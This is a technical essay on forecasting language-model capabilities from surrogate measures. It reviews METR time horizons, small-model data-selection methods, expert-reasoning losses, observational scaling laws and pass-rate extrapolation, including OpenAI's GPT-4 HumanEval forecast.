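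The local learning coefficient is a more general measure that might avoid the need to know the mechanism. It describes how flat the loss is around a model's current parameters, and researchers can estimate it without knowing what the model is learning. Its value changes at points in training that match known stages of development. However, Barez and colleagues report that researchers have so far matched these changes to events only after training, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance. They also caution that studies have not shown that the numerical findings from grokking carry over to training large language models.

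### Fitting METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a surrogate that its developers first fitted to existing models and then applied to new ones. They give AI models a set of software and research tasks and record how long each task takes a skilled person. For each model, they fit a curve to its chance of success on tasks of different lengths. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

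where t is the time a person needs, b is the steepness of the curve, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon rescales the model's success rate into human working time. This scale is less arbitrary than the "addition index" above, because METR can measure how long people take without looking at how AI models perform. But horizons need not grow along a simple curve.

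METR published the method in March 2025. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version with more tasks, which lets researchers compare the original trend with later models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes on the original tasks. If horizons had continued to double every seven months, the best model nine months later would have had a horizon of about 2.3 hours. METR measured 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, but the range of uncertainty was 1.8 to 21 hours, so the old trend could still have held. On the new set of tasks, the same calculation gives 2.4 hours, while METR measured 5.3 hours, with a range of 2.8 to 12. Horizons therefore kept growing quickly, as the old trend implied, but probably faster than it implied.

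The forecast for the following year depends heavily on where the trend line begins. The table uses the doubling times METR gave in January 2026 and starts from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

Each of these lines fits past models reasonably well, but their forecasts differ almost fivefold. A researcher who waits for the results can see which starting point was best, but a forecaster has to decide beforehand whether the faster growth since 2024 will last.

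Changes to the tasks also affected the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to correct faults or include tasks that had since passed its quality checks. As a result, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR considers the new set an improvement, but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably reflect a slightly different trend. There is no sign that METR chose them to speed up the trend, but a surrogate is only partly fixed in advance if its tasks can change after results come in.

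### The choice of 50%

The success rate at which to measure the horizon is another choice. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026, by which time the estimate for Opus 4.5 had come down to 4.9 hours:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
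| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon became nearly 2.5 times as long, but the 80% horizon became only about 1.4 times as long. The 50% horizon was six times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 and about ten times for Opus 4.6. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it will care more about the 80% horizon, and could not have predicted it from the 50% horizon alone.

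The difference could be partly due to chance, because the estimates are very uncertain. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. This is largely because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. A test can't measure how far apart models are when they all score near the top, as the best models now do on easy tests, or near zero, as small models do on hard ones.

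### Whether equal steps are equally hard

The time-horizon graph has a logarithmic vertical axis, so going from 3 to 30 minutes looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. He fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

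The curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so tasks that take people half an hour were not much harder for AI models than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This could explain some of the rapid growth since 2024, during which the best models' horizons grew from a few minutes to several hours. A model improving at a steady rate would cross the flat stretch quickly, and its horizon would seem to grow suddenly faster. If so, growth should slow after the flat stretch, and a forecaster who extended the fast trend would overshoot. But Fithian could find the flat stretch only because AI models had already crossed it. If there is another one among tasks that take weeks or months, we can't tell from today's results where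 it is.

### A trend over time, not compute

METR's graph has release dates on its horizontal axis, not training compute. Over time, developers spend more on computing power, collect better data and find better ways to train models, and the trend combines the effects of all three. If these efforts continue at a similar pace, the trend can be used to estimate when some company will probably build a model with a certain horizon. But a developer can't use it to predict what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do, or which of two training recipes is better.

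The trend also follows the best models available at each date, so it would never fall even if many new models were worse than older ones. METR doesn't measure every model, and according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it may skip some releases entirely because its capacity is limited. This is reasonable for tracking the frontier, but a company about to train a model doesn't know whether that model will set a record.

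### Newer tests of the trend

METR has since extended its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

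This suggests a further selection effect, because large tests are much easier to build from tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs correctly. Developers can also train models more easily on these tasks, because they can reward correct answers automatically. The surrogate may therefore improve faster than the wider set of abilities that people want to predict. The November results are consistent with this, but they cover only two kinds of judgment task, which is too few to show how large the gap is.

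In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the same criticism using companies' internal data. He reports that the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and employees may give models harder work as the models improve. But this is the right kind of test because it compares the surrogate's trend with the work it is supposed to represent.

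Forecasts from time horizons can also be much too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning first. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimated that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably already had a horizon between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all their tasks, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes they had predicted for 2028.

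## Methods for choosing a surrogate in advance

A developer can use a surrogate to rank options, such as two sets of training text, or to forecast the score a particular model will reach. A surrogate that does one of these well can do the other badly.

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had scored 60.4% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They then used a model one-seventh the size to predict the score of another 7-billion-parameter model trained on different text. They predicted 54.3%, but the true score was 44.6%. The prediction would have led a developer to correctly choose the first text, but it was almost ten points too high.

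Forecasts can also be close to the true scores and still rank recipes in the wrong order. Suppose two recipes will score 50% and 51%, and their forecasts are 50.8% and 50.2%. Both forecasts are within a point of the truth, but the worse recipe has the higher forecast.

Ranking options is usually easier than forecasting a level of accuracy because it doesn't require the exact function linking the surrogate to accuracy. If accuracy always rises with the surrogate, the option with the higher surrogate value at full size also has the higher accuracy. The developer then only needs the surrogate to put the options in the same order in small models as in large ones.

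### Twenty-five bodies of training text

To measure how often small-model results rank options correctly, researchers must also train large models on the losing options, which developers normally want to avoid. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this at a modest scale in *DataDecide*. They prepared 25 datasets from public collections such as C4 and FineWeb by mixing sources, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. On each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter.

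The 25 texts make 300 pairs. In each pair, the winner is the text whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher accuracy, averaged over the three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small models pick the same winner:

decision accuracy = (number of pairs where ŷ_A − ŷ_B and y_A − y_B have the same sign) / (number of pairs)

Here y_A and y_B are the true scores of the large models trained on texts A and B, and ŷ_A and ŷ_B are the scores predicted from the small models. Guessing gives about 50%.

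The simplest method is to train one small model on each training dataset and compare the models' accuracy. With models of 150 million parameters, which take roughly 2% of the compute of the large ones, this method correctly predicted which dataset would produce the better large model in about 80% of pairs, based on average accuracy across ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried two-stage forecasts. For each text, they fitted

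L(C) = A/C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b,

where C is training compute, L is the loss on the task's answers, and the other letters are constants. They then chose the text with the higher predicted accuracy. They tested eight versions of this method, and none made better decisions for the same compute than comparing models of a single size.

This is surprising, because comparing texts at one model size can't predict whether one will overtake another as models grow. The curves often did cross, although real crossings were hard to tell from noise. The two-stage method can in principle predict crossings, but it requires estimating seven constants for each text, and errors in those estimates seem to have cancelled out the advantage.

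### Which probability to measure

The researchers then replaced accuracy in the small models with smoother metrics, while still trying to predict which text would give the large models higher accuracy. One metric was the average probability of the correct answer. Another, total probability, was the sum of the probabilities of all the answer options. Two others compared the correct answer with the other options. One measured its share of the total probability, and the other measured its lead over the most probable wrong answer.

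For small models, the first two measurements were at least as good as the others on most tasks, and clearly better on five of the ten. The probability-based measurements gave decision accuracy above 80% on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, with 0.01% of the target compute.

This can be reconciled with the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that the probability of the correct option is a poor guide to accuracy unless one also knows the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues were asking whether a model answers a particular question correctly, while Magnusson and colleagues were comparing training texts. Total probability can rise because a model favors wrong answers, but Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a higher probability on wrong but relevant answers may show that the training text covered the subject. A tiny model trained on a lot of chemistry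 may assign a fairly high probability to all the chemical answers without favoring the right one, and a larger model trained on the same text may learn to distinguish them.

The advantage disappears as the small models grow. When they used more than about a tenth of the target compute, accuracy and the two measurements of competition tended to lead to better decisions, and the simple probabilities sometimes led to worse decisions as scale increased. A developer therefore has to choose a surrogate that suits the difference in compute between the small models and the large one, without knowing exactly where the best choice changes.

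Some tasks remained hard to predict. On two sets of programming problems, choosing by the small models' accuracy was little better than guessing, while choosing by the probability they gave the correct answer raised decision accuracy to about 80%. On two sets of math problems, no surrogate helped much. Decision accuracy rose above 80% on these only when the researchers also scored the large models by the probability of the correct answer. Scoring them this way shows the developer which text will make correct solutions more probable, but not which will lead to more correct solutions.

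These results come from models of at most 1 billion parameters and mostly from multiple-choice tests. The researchers also chose the surrogate partly in hindsight, since they had to adjust the probabilities for the length of each answer and reported the adjustment that had worked best on most tasks.

### Signal and noise

A developer would like to know beforehand which benchmarks and surrogates will give reliable rankings. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a test that needs only small models. It compares how far apart the models' scores are with how much a single model's score wobbles near the end of training:

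signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few scores / its average score

Suppose small models trained on 25 texts score between 30% and 36%, with an average of 33%, and each model's score typically varies by half a point between its last few saved copies. Dividing the six-point range and the half-point variation by the average gives a signal of 0.18 and a noise of 0.015, for a ratio of 12. If the score varied by three points instead, the ratio would be 2, and much of the ranking could be due to chance.

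Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. A benchmark can separate models widely but be too noisy to trust, as ARC Challenge was, or have little noise but give models scores that are too close together.

Developers can use the ratio to improve a benchmark by keeping only the parts with the highest ratios. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. The discarded subjects were often faulty. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

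Heineman and colleagues also replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. On the Minerva MATH problem set, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6 and decision accuracy from 51% to 90%. However, they calculate decision accuracy by scoring the small and large models with the same metric. The 90% therefore seems to mean that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. Magnusson and colleagues found the same thing when they changed the target for math.

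Less noise doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. On SQuAD, a reading test, bits per byte had a slightly higher signal-to-noise ratio than the original score, but the error in predicting the result of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

The ratio can help a developer reject a bad surrogate, but it can't show that a surrogate is valid. For example, the average length of a model's answers might differ greatly between training texts and hardly vary from one saved copy to the next. Average length would then have an excellent ratio, but it might not indicate whether the answers are correct.

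### Reading an expert's reasoning

Math performance is hard to predict partly because small models are so bad at math. Koh and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, tended to fall as training continued, while much larger models trained on the same text improved steadily. Even the probability of the correct answer can be erratic. Benchmark answers often have a terse or unusual format that small models have rarely seen, so the probability partly measures how familiar the format is.

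In the rBridge method, a stronger model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and researchers measure how well the small model predicts each token of that reasoning. The small model doesn't have to solve the problems itself, and the reasoning is closer to its training data than the benchmarks' own answers are. Across five benchmarks, a 1-billion-parameter model's average loss was 74.7% lower on the reasoning than on those answers.

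Some tokens in the reasoning matter more than others. In a solution that adds up digits, the word "sum" may be essential, while a line break is not. The method therefore multiplies the small model's loss on each token by a weight:

weighted loss = −log p_small(token) × w(token)

The weight w is the probability the stronger model gave to the token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two models may split text into tokens differently, so the method assigns the stronger model's probabilities to individual letters and averages them over each of the small model's tokens. The idea is that a strong model will be more confident about the steps the solution requires than about style. This is only roughly true, because a strong model is also confident about many trivial words.

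Koh and colleagues first tested the method on the 25 training texts from DataDecide, using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. It reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% on two benchmarks. The best of the other surrogates they tried needed at least 100 times as much compute to make equally good decisions.

They then tried to predict levels by comparing a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model, both trained on the same text, at 15 points in training. For each surrogate, they fitted a curve from the small model's value to the large model's accuracy and tested it on points left out of the fit. The results below are averages over six benchmarks in math, science, common sense and programming. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

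| Surrogate measured on the small model | R² of the fitted curve | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or pass rate | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Token edit distance | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| Loss on the benchmark's answers | 0.49 | 5.2 |
| Loss on the expert's reasoning | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| rBridge | 0.87 | 1.4 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from using the expert's reasoning, and the weights add very little. Token edit distance, which produced a smooth curve for GPT-3's arithmetic performance, was hardly better than accuracy here.

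The researchers needed the large model's accuracy to fit the curve, so these errors don't measure the accuracy of a forecast made before training. But a developer who already has a large model could reuse its curve for a new training text. Koh and colleagues did this in the CommonsenseQA example. They fitted a curve for each of five benchmarks on one text, then trained a small model on a second text and used the curves to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model.

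On the other four benchmarks, the predictions were within 1.5 points. The method also identified the better text on all five, but this is only one pair of texts, and always choosing the first text would have been right on four. For the predicted scores, a fairer baseline is to assume that the new text will give the same scores as the old one. That assumption would be wrong by 5.0 points on average, compared with 2.5 for rBridge. The curve was useful for the new text, but on CommonsenseQA it missed most of a 16-point drop.

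### Eighty candidates from one reading

Koh and colleagues proposed one formula, while Patel and colleagues built 80 candidate surrogates and used results on some tasks to choose one for other tasks. Their candidates also come from running a model on expert solutions, which people or stronger models may have written. The method requires only the text of these solutions, so it works even when the expert's probabilities are unknown.

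At each token of a solution, they calculate ten statistics from the probabilities that the candidate model gives to the possible next tokens:

- the loss on the expert's token
- whether that token is the model's first choice, or among its top two, three or five
- the token's rank, and 1 divided by that rank
- how spread out the model's probabilities are (their entropy)
- how far the expert's token falls behind the model's favorite
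- the probability of the model's favorite when that favorite is not the expert's token

They then average each statistic over the solution in eight ways. One gives every token equal weight. Others give more weight to common tokens, rare tokens, tokens where the model is uncertain, or tokens where it disagrees with the expert. In general,

surrogate = Σ (m_t × w_t) / Σ w_t,

where m_t is the statistic at token t and w_t is its weight. They reverse the sign where necessary, so that a higher value should mean a better model. Ten statistics and eight weightings give 80 surrogates from a single reading.

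The weights can change which model looks better. Suppose a solution has two common tokens, each with a weight of 0.1, and two rare ones, each with a weight of 0.9. One model's first choice is correct for both common tokens and one rare one. A second model's first choice is correct for one common token and both rare ones. Both models would score 0.75 with equal weights, but with these weights the first scores 0.55 and the second 0.95. If the rare tokens are the key numbers in a calculation, the second model may well be better at math.

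### The cost of not knowing the answer

The first test was to rank the 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, including competition math, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Loss on web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with performance in this comparison. In each round, the researchers chose a surrogate using four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then tested it on the other two benchmarks. They did this for all 15 possible pairs of held-out benchmarks and repeated the process with 20 random selections of models.

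They also chose surrogates with all the results in view, to see how well any choice from the set could have done:

| Surrogate | Rank correlation when chosen with all results | Rank correlation on benchmarks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Best single surrogate | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The difference between the columns estimates how much hindsight raises the correlation. It is only 0.08 for a single surrogate and 0.10 for three, even though there are 82,160 ways to pick three surrogates from 80, before choosing their weights. So most of the best combination's apparent success was not luck. A statistical method that learned weights for all 80 surrogates at once did slightly better on the held-out benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.81.

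Not knowing the answer could do more harm to a developer facing a new problem. The researchers calculated the correlations over all 18 models, including those they had used to choose the surrogate, so only the benchmarks were entirely new. They also decided after seeing results to use only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, because this had worked better than using the whole solution.

The number of known benchmarks matters too. When the researchers could use only one benchmark to choose a surrogate and had to predict the other five, the correlation fell to between about 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models they had. With one benchmark, they couldn't tell a surrogate that works generally from one that happens to suit that benchmark.

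rBridge managed a correlation of only 0.33 on the same 18 models. Koh and colleagues had designed it to compare training texts, not finished models from different families, so this doesn't contradict their results. It does show that a surrogate that works for one decision may fail at another.

### No metric that wins everywhere

Patel and colleagues also tried to rank the 25 training datasets from DataDecide. Their best surrogate measured how often the expert's token was among the model's top five choices, with more weight on common tokens. It reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 with models of about 4 million parameters, which took roughly 1/100,000 of the target compute. Ranking the datasets by the small models' accuracy would have taken about 10,000 times as much compute to do as well.

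This result is less secure than the one for the 18 reasoning models. The researchers picked the best of the 80 surrogates after seeing how each had ranked the texts, and they don't describe testing it on texts or benchmarks that weren't used to choose it. Some of its lead may be due to luck, but its advantage over accuracy is large enough that luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

The winning surrogate would have been a strange choice for ranking reasoning models, where the best single surrogate gave more weight to rare tokens. In the best combination of three, agreement with the expert on common tokens counted against a model. Patel and colleagues explain that nearly all capable models predict common words well, so rare tokens distinguish them. Models with 4 million parameters are still learning the common tokens. The best surrogate therefore depends on what the models being compared have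 yet to learn, and a developer can't assume that the best one for one decision will work for the next.

### From ranking to forecasting

In their final experiments, Patel and colleagues predicted the accuracy that OLMo-3-7B, an openly available model, would reach on ten benchmarks by the end of its training. They used copies of the model saved during the first 80,000 steps. The full training run took 1.4 million steps and about 18 times as much compute.

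To choose a separate surrogate for each benchmark, they fitted curves to the first half of the early copies, tested them on the second half, and kept the surrogate that extrapolated best. Then they refitted its curve to all the early copies. This test is a smaller version of the real forecast and requires no knowledge of the final result, so a developer could use the same method.

The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for loss on web text and 5.5 for a direct forecast from compute. The averages hide large differences, as these four benchmarks show:

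| Benchmark | Error with chosen surrogate | Error with loss | Error with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The chosen surrogate was the most accurate on five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues write that it was comparable to the best method on the rest, but that claim is hard to accept for ARC Easy or OpenBookQA. Each benchmark has only one forecast, and all the forecasts come from the same training run, so some of the very small errors are probably due to luck. More usefully, forecasts from the chosen surrogates were never off by more than seven points, while those from loss and from compute were each off by more than ten at least twice.

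The experiment also appears to test only half of a two-stage forecast. The researchers plotted accuracy against the surrogate, fitted a curve to the early copies, and checked whether the final model lay near it. This check required the final model's surrogate value, which a developer at step 80,000 would have to predict before using the curve to predict accuracy. Someone forecasting from compute doesn't have this problem, because the planned number of steps is known.

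They tested the other half separately. On the six hard reasoning benchmarks, they fitted surrogates to the first 350,000 steps with a power law,

f(t) = a − b × t^(−c),

where t is the number of training steps and a, b and c are constants. They then predicted the surrogates' values at about four times the compute. The average error was 3% of the range the surrogate covered during training. This is encouraging, but it involved different benchmarks and a much shorter extrapolation than the 18-fold one, so nobody can simply combine the two results into a complete forecast.

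All these forecasts follow one model of fixed size over time. Patel and colleagues have not shown that the same curves would hold from a small model to a large one. They also have not tested their method on long documents, open-ended writing or tasks for AI agents. They list the effect of weaker experts as an open question, which matters for tasks that no current model can do well because people may have to write the solutions.

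### Other benchmarks as the surrogate

Scores on certain easy tests can serve as a surrogate if models that do well on them later prove good at a harder task. This method doesn't require a model's probabilities, so it works even for companies' private models, as long as someone can run the tests on them.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 publicly available models on eight common benchmarks. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the others, so three weighted combinations of the scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first was close to general ability, the second emphasized math and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming. Writing these three numbers as S, the method predicts the score on a new task as

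y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α))),

where the constants α and β come from models whose score on the new task is already known.

The researchers fitted this formula to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, using four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Its root-mean-square error was between 6 and 11 percentage points, compared with between 11 and 35 when they used training compute in place of S. Predictions from compute were worse partly because model families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, while S measures the ability directly.

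They also tested the method more strictly by publishing their formulas in May 2024, before the models to be predicted had come out. By September, they had collected 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and reported that the formulas predicted these models' scores accurately too. Both the surrogate and the link function were fixed in advance, so hindsight about the new models can't explain the result.

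But the formula predicted one test result from others, so someone had to train each new model and run the common benchmarks before using it. This can save the cost of a difficult evaluation, but not the cost of training. To predict the result for a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would also have to forecast S. This might be possible for a larger member of a known family, because the main component of S rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly apply to pretraining decisions. They also warn that questions from the common benchmarks may have appeared in a model's training text, which would raise its scores without improving the ability those scores are supposed to represent.

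Ruan and colleagues used all eight benchmarks and derived the weights from the data. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, select a few benchmarks that resemble the target task. They collect a group of models' scores on the target and on each candidate benchmark, put the scores on a common scale, and look for candidates whose pattern of scores across the models is similar to the target's. Because the selection depends on which models are in the group, they repeat the comparison with random subsets and prefer a similarity measure that consistently yields the same benchmarks. They then check that small models give stable results on those benchmarks, and combine the scores into a prediction.

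The case study, on models' ability to use tools such as web browsers, reports a strong correlation between predicted and actual performance. Because it covers only one ability, it can't show how often the method works. The method also needs some models that can already do the target task, since otherwise there would be no pattern of scores to match.

### Agents and further training

AI agents are a harder test for all these methods, because they take many actions and their surroundings respond. Ruan and colleagues fitted their method to weaker models, then predicted the strongest models' scores on two collections of agent tasks. The typical error was about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection, and 6 points for GPT-4 on the other. Programming ability had the greatest weight in both forecasts. These are only three predictions, about 2023 models that did much simpler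 work than agents do now.

It is less clear how the methods that use expert solutions would apply to agents. A math problem may have a few standard solutions, but an agent can often complete a task in many different ways. A good agent might give the expert's next click a low probability because it is more likely to take another route that works just as well.

Patel and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B-Think through further training to reason and predicted surrogate values at nearly twice the number of steps. The average error was 3.8% of the surrogate's range, but it was 11% on AIME, a math competition with only 30 problems. The chosen surrogates had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy across the saved copies of the model. This suggests that the approach can still work when the training method changes, at least for one small model.

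### Bringing an ability forward

The methods above look for something measurable in models that can't yet do the task. Another approach is to make small models able to do it by finetuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task after their main training is finished. According to Patel and colleagues, Snell and others used finetuning in 2024 to make an ability appear in smaller models, and fitted a law to how the point at which it appears moves. Some small models then score above chance on the original metric, but the forecaster still has to work out where the ability would appear without finetuning.

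Koh and colleagues tested a simpler version. They finetuned copies of their 1-billion-parameter model and used the resulting accuracy to predict that of the 13-billion-parameter model. On the four benchmarks they tried, the average error was 5.1 percentage points, compared with 4.4 when they used the small model's accuracy without finetuning. Finetuning reduced the error on both sets of math problems but increased it on science questions and CommonsenseQA. Koh and colleagues did not use the law that Snell and colleagues proposed, so these results are only weak evidence against it. But they show that raising a small model's accuracy above chance isn't enough. Its score must also rise and fall with that of the large model, and finetuning can teach a small model to pass a test in a way that is largely unrelated to what the large one has learned.

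## How forecasts fixed in advance have turned out

OpenAI wrote down a forecast for GPT-4 before it knew the model's results. Researchers at Meta, Apple and elsewhere have fitted curves only to small models, but they published their forecasts together with the results, so they could have chosen the method, or which benchmarks to show, after seeing what worked.

### GPT-4 and the pass rate on programming problems

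A model's pass rate on a programming problem is the share of its repeated attempts that pass all the tests. The pass rate can reveal progress that a single attempt would miss, but it still counts only fully correct answers.

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the developers describe using pass rates to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that ask for short functions in the programming language Python. They fitted this formula to smaller models:

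−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average is over a group of problems. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as the pass rate falls. Suppose k is 0.1 and a small model has a pass rate of 1% on every problem, so the left side is 4.6. With 1,000 times as much compute, the left side halves to 2.3, which corresponds to a pass rate of 10%.

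OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. The smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The method takes the logarithm of each pass rate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so it works only if every small model solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts.

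OpenAI shows the result for the third-easiest group, a set of 23 problems, and calls the forecast very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI doesn't report the forecast errors as numbers or disclose GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

The forecast's failure on the easiest problems is surprising, because small models' pass rates are easiest to measure there. OpenAI does not explain it. The forecast may have failed because its formula lets the pass rate approach 100%, while an ambiguous problem description may cause some failures at any scale. OpenAI notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow. One such problem could greatly lower the average logarithm in a group where all the other pass rates are near 100%.

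The 15 hardest problems are a more serious omission. They are only 9% of HumanEval, but a developer would most want a forecast for these problems, since small models could hardly solve them.

The average logarithm of the pass rate also differs from the original metric. Suppose one model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while another always solves the first and solves the second 1% of the time. Both have the same average logarithm, but the first model's average pass rate is 10% and the second's is just over 50%. Grouping problems by difficulty makes the two metrics agree more closely, because pass rates within a group are more alike. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval as a whole, but OpenAI does not report a forecast of that score.

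### Sampling until a success

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, published a similar method in full. They call it PassUntil. A model keeps answering the same question until it has produced r correct answers, and if this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is

PU = r / K.

Given enough samples, this can measure arbitrarily low pass rates. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, each success takes about 100,000 samples on average. Hu and colleagues sampled until they had one or two successes or reached a limit of 100,000 samples (10,000 on HumanEval). A model with a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 would reach the 100,000-sample limit without any success 37% of the time.

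Stopping at the first success also makes the estimate noisy and, on average, too high. A lucky success on the tenth attempt gives an estimate of 10%, however low the true rate is. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the average estimate is about 11 times too high. To measure this rate to within about 10%, a researcher would need about 100 successes, which would take about 10 million samples per question.

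At such low rates, accidental successes matter too. One task was to name a film from emojis describing its plot. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 questions because the film's title was a common word, such as "it", which a model might write by chance. For the same reason, the method does not suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time or more.

To extrapolate the pass rate, they started from the loss. If the loss on every token of the correct answer falls toward zero as the same power of model size N, the probability of the whole answer is

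P = exp(−c × N^(−α)),

where c and α are positive constants. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula, with model size in place of compute. It implies that log(−log P) is a straight line when plotted against log N.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted the formula to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the pass rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, which used about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the average pass rate, and another by fitting a separate curve to each question and averaging the resulting forecasts. The errors below are relative to the actual pass rate.

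| Task | Actual pass rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (trained on code) | 5.99% | 9% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (trained on code and text) | 4.28% | 21% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates | 0.35% | 9% | 1.7% |
| Films from emojis | 0.26% | 9% | 19% |

Separate curves helped on three of the four because questions differ greatly in difficulty. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, it rose from zero to 0.8%. The easy problem dominates the average, but its pass rate has little room left to rise, so further gains in the average will have to come from problems like the hard one.

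The headline error of 0.05% is the best of four results. A match that close must be partly luck, because the same method missed by 19% on the film questions. The extrapolation was also short, and the target model still failed about 94% of its attempts at HumanEval.

The forecasts with separate curves also relied on a second surrogate. For problems that small models almost never solved, Hu and colleagues predicted the loss on the reference answer and converted it into a pass rate, using a relationship they had measured on easier problems. They could not calculate the pass rate from the probability of the reference answer, because a programming problem has many correct solutions and a model can produce the same text with different tokens.

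### When an exact measurement misses a change in trend

When each question is scored on one sampled answer, the average pass rate is the original metric measured with more attempts. It needs no link function, so it can't diverge from the original metric as a translation loss can. But even perfect measurements of small models don't show whether their trend will continue.

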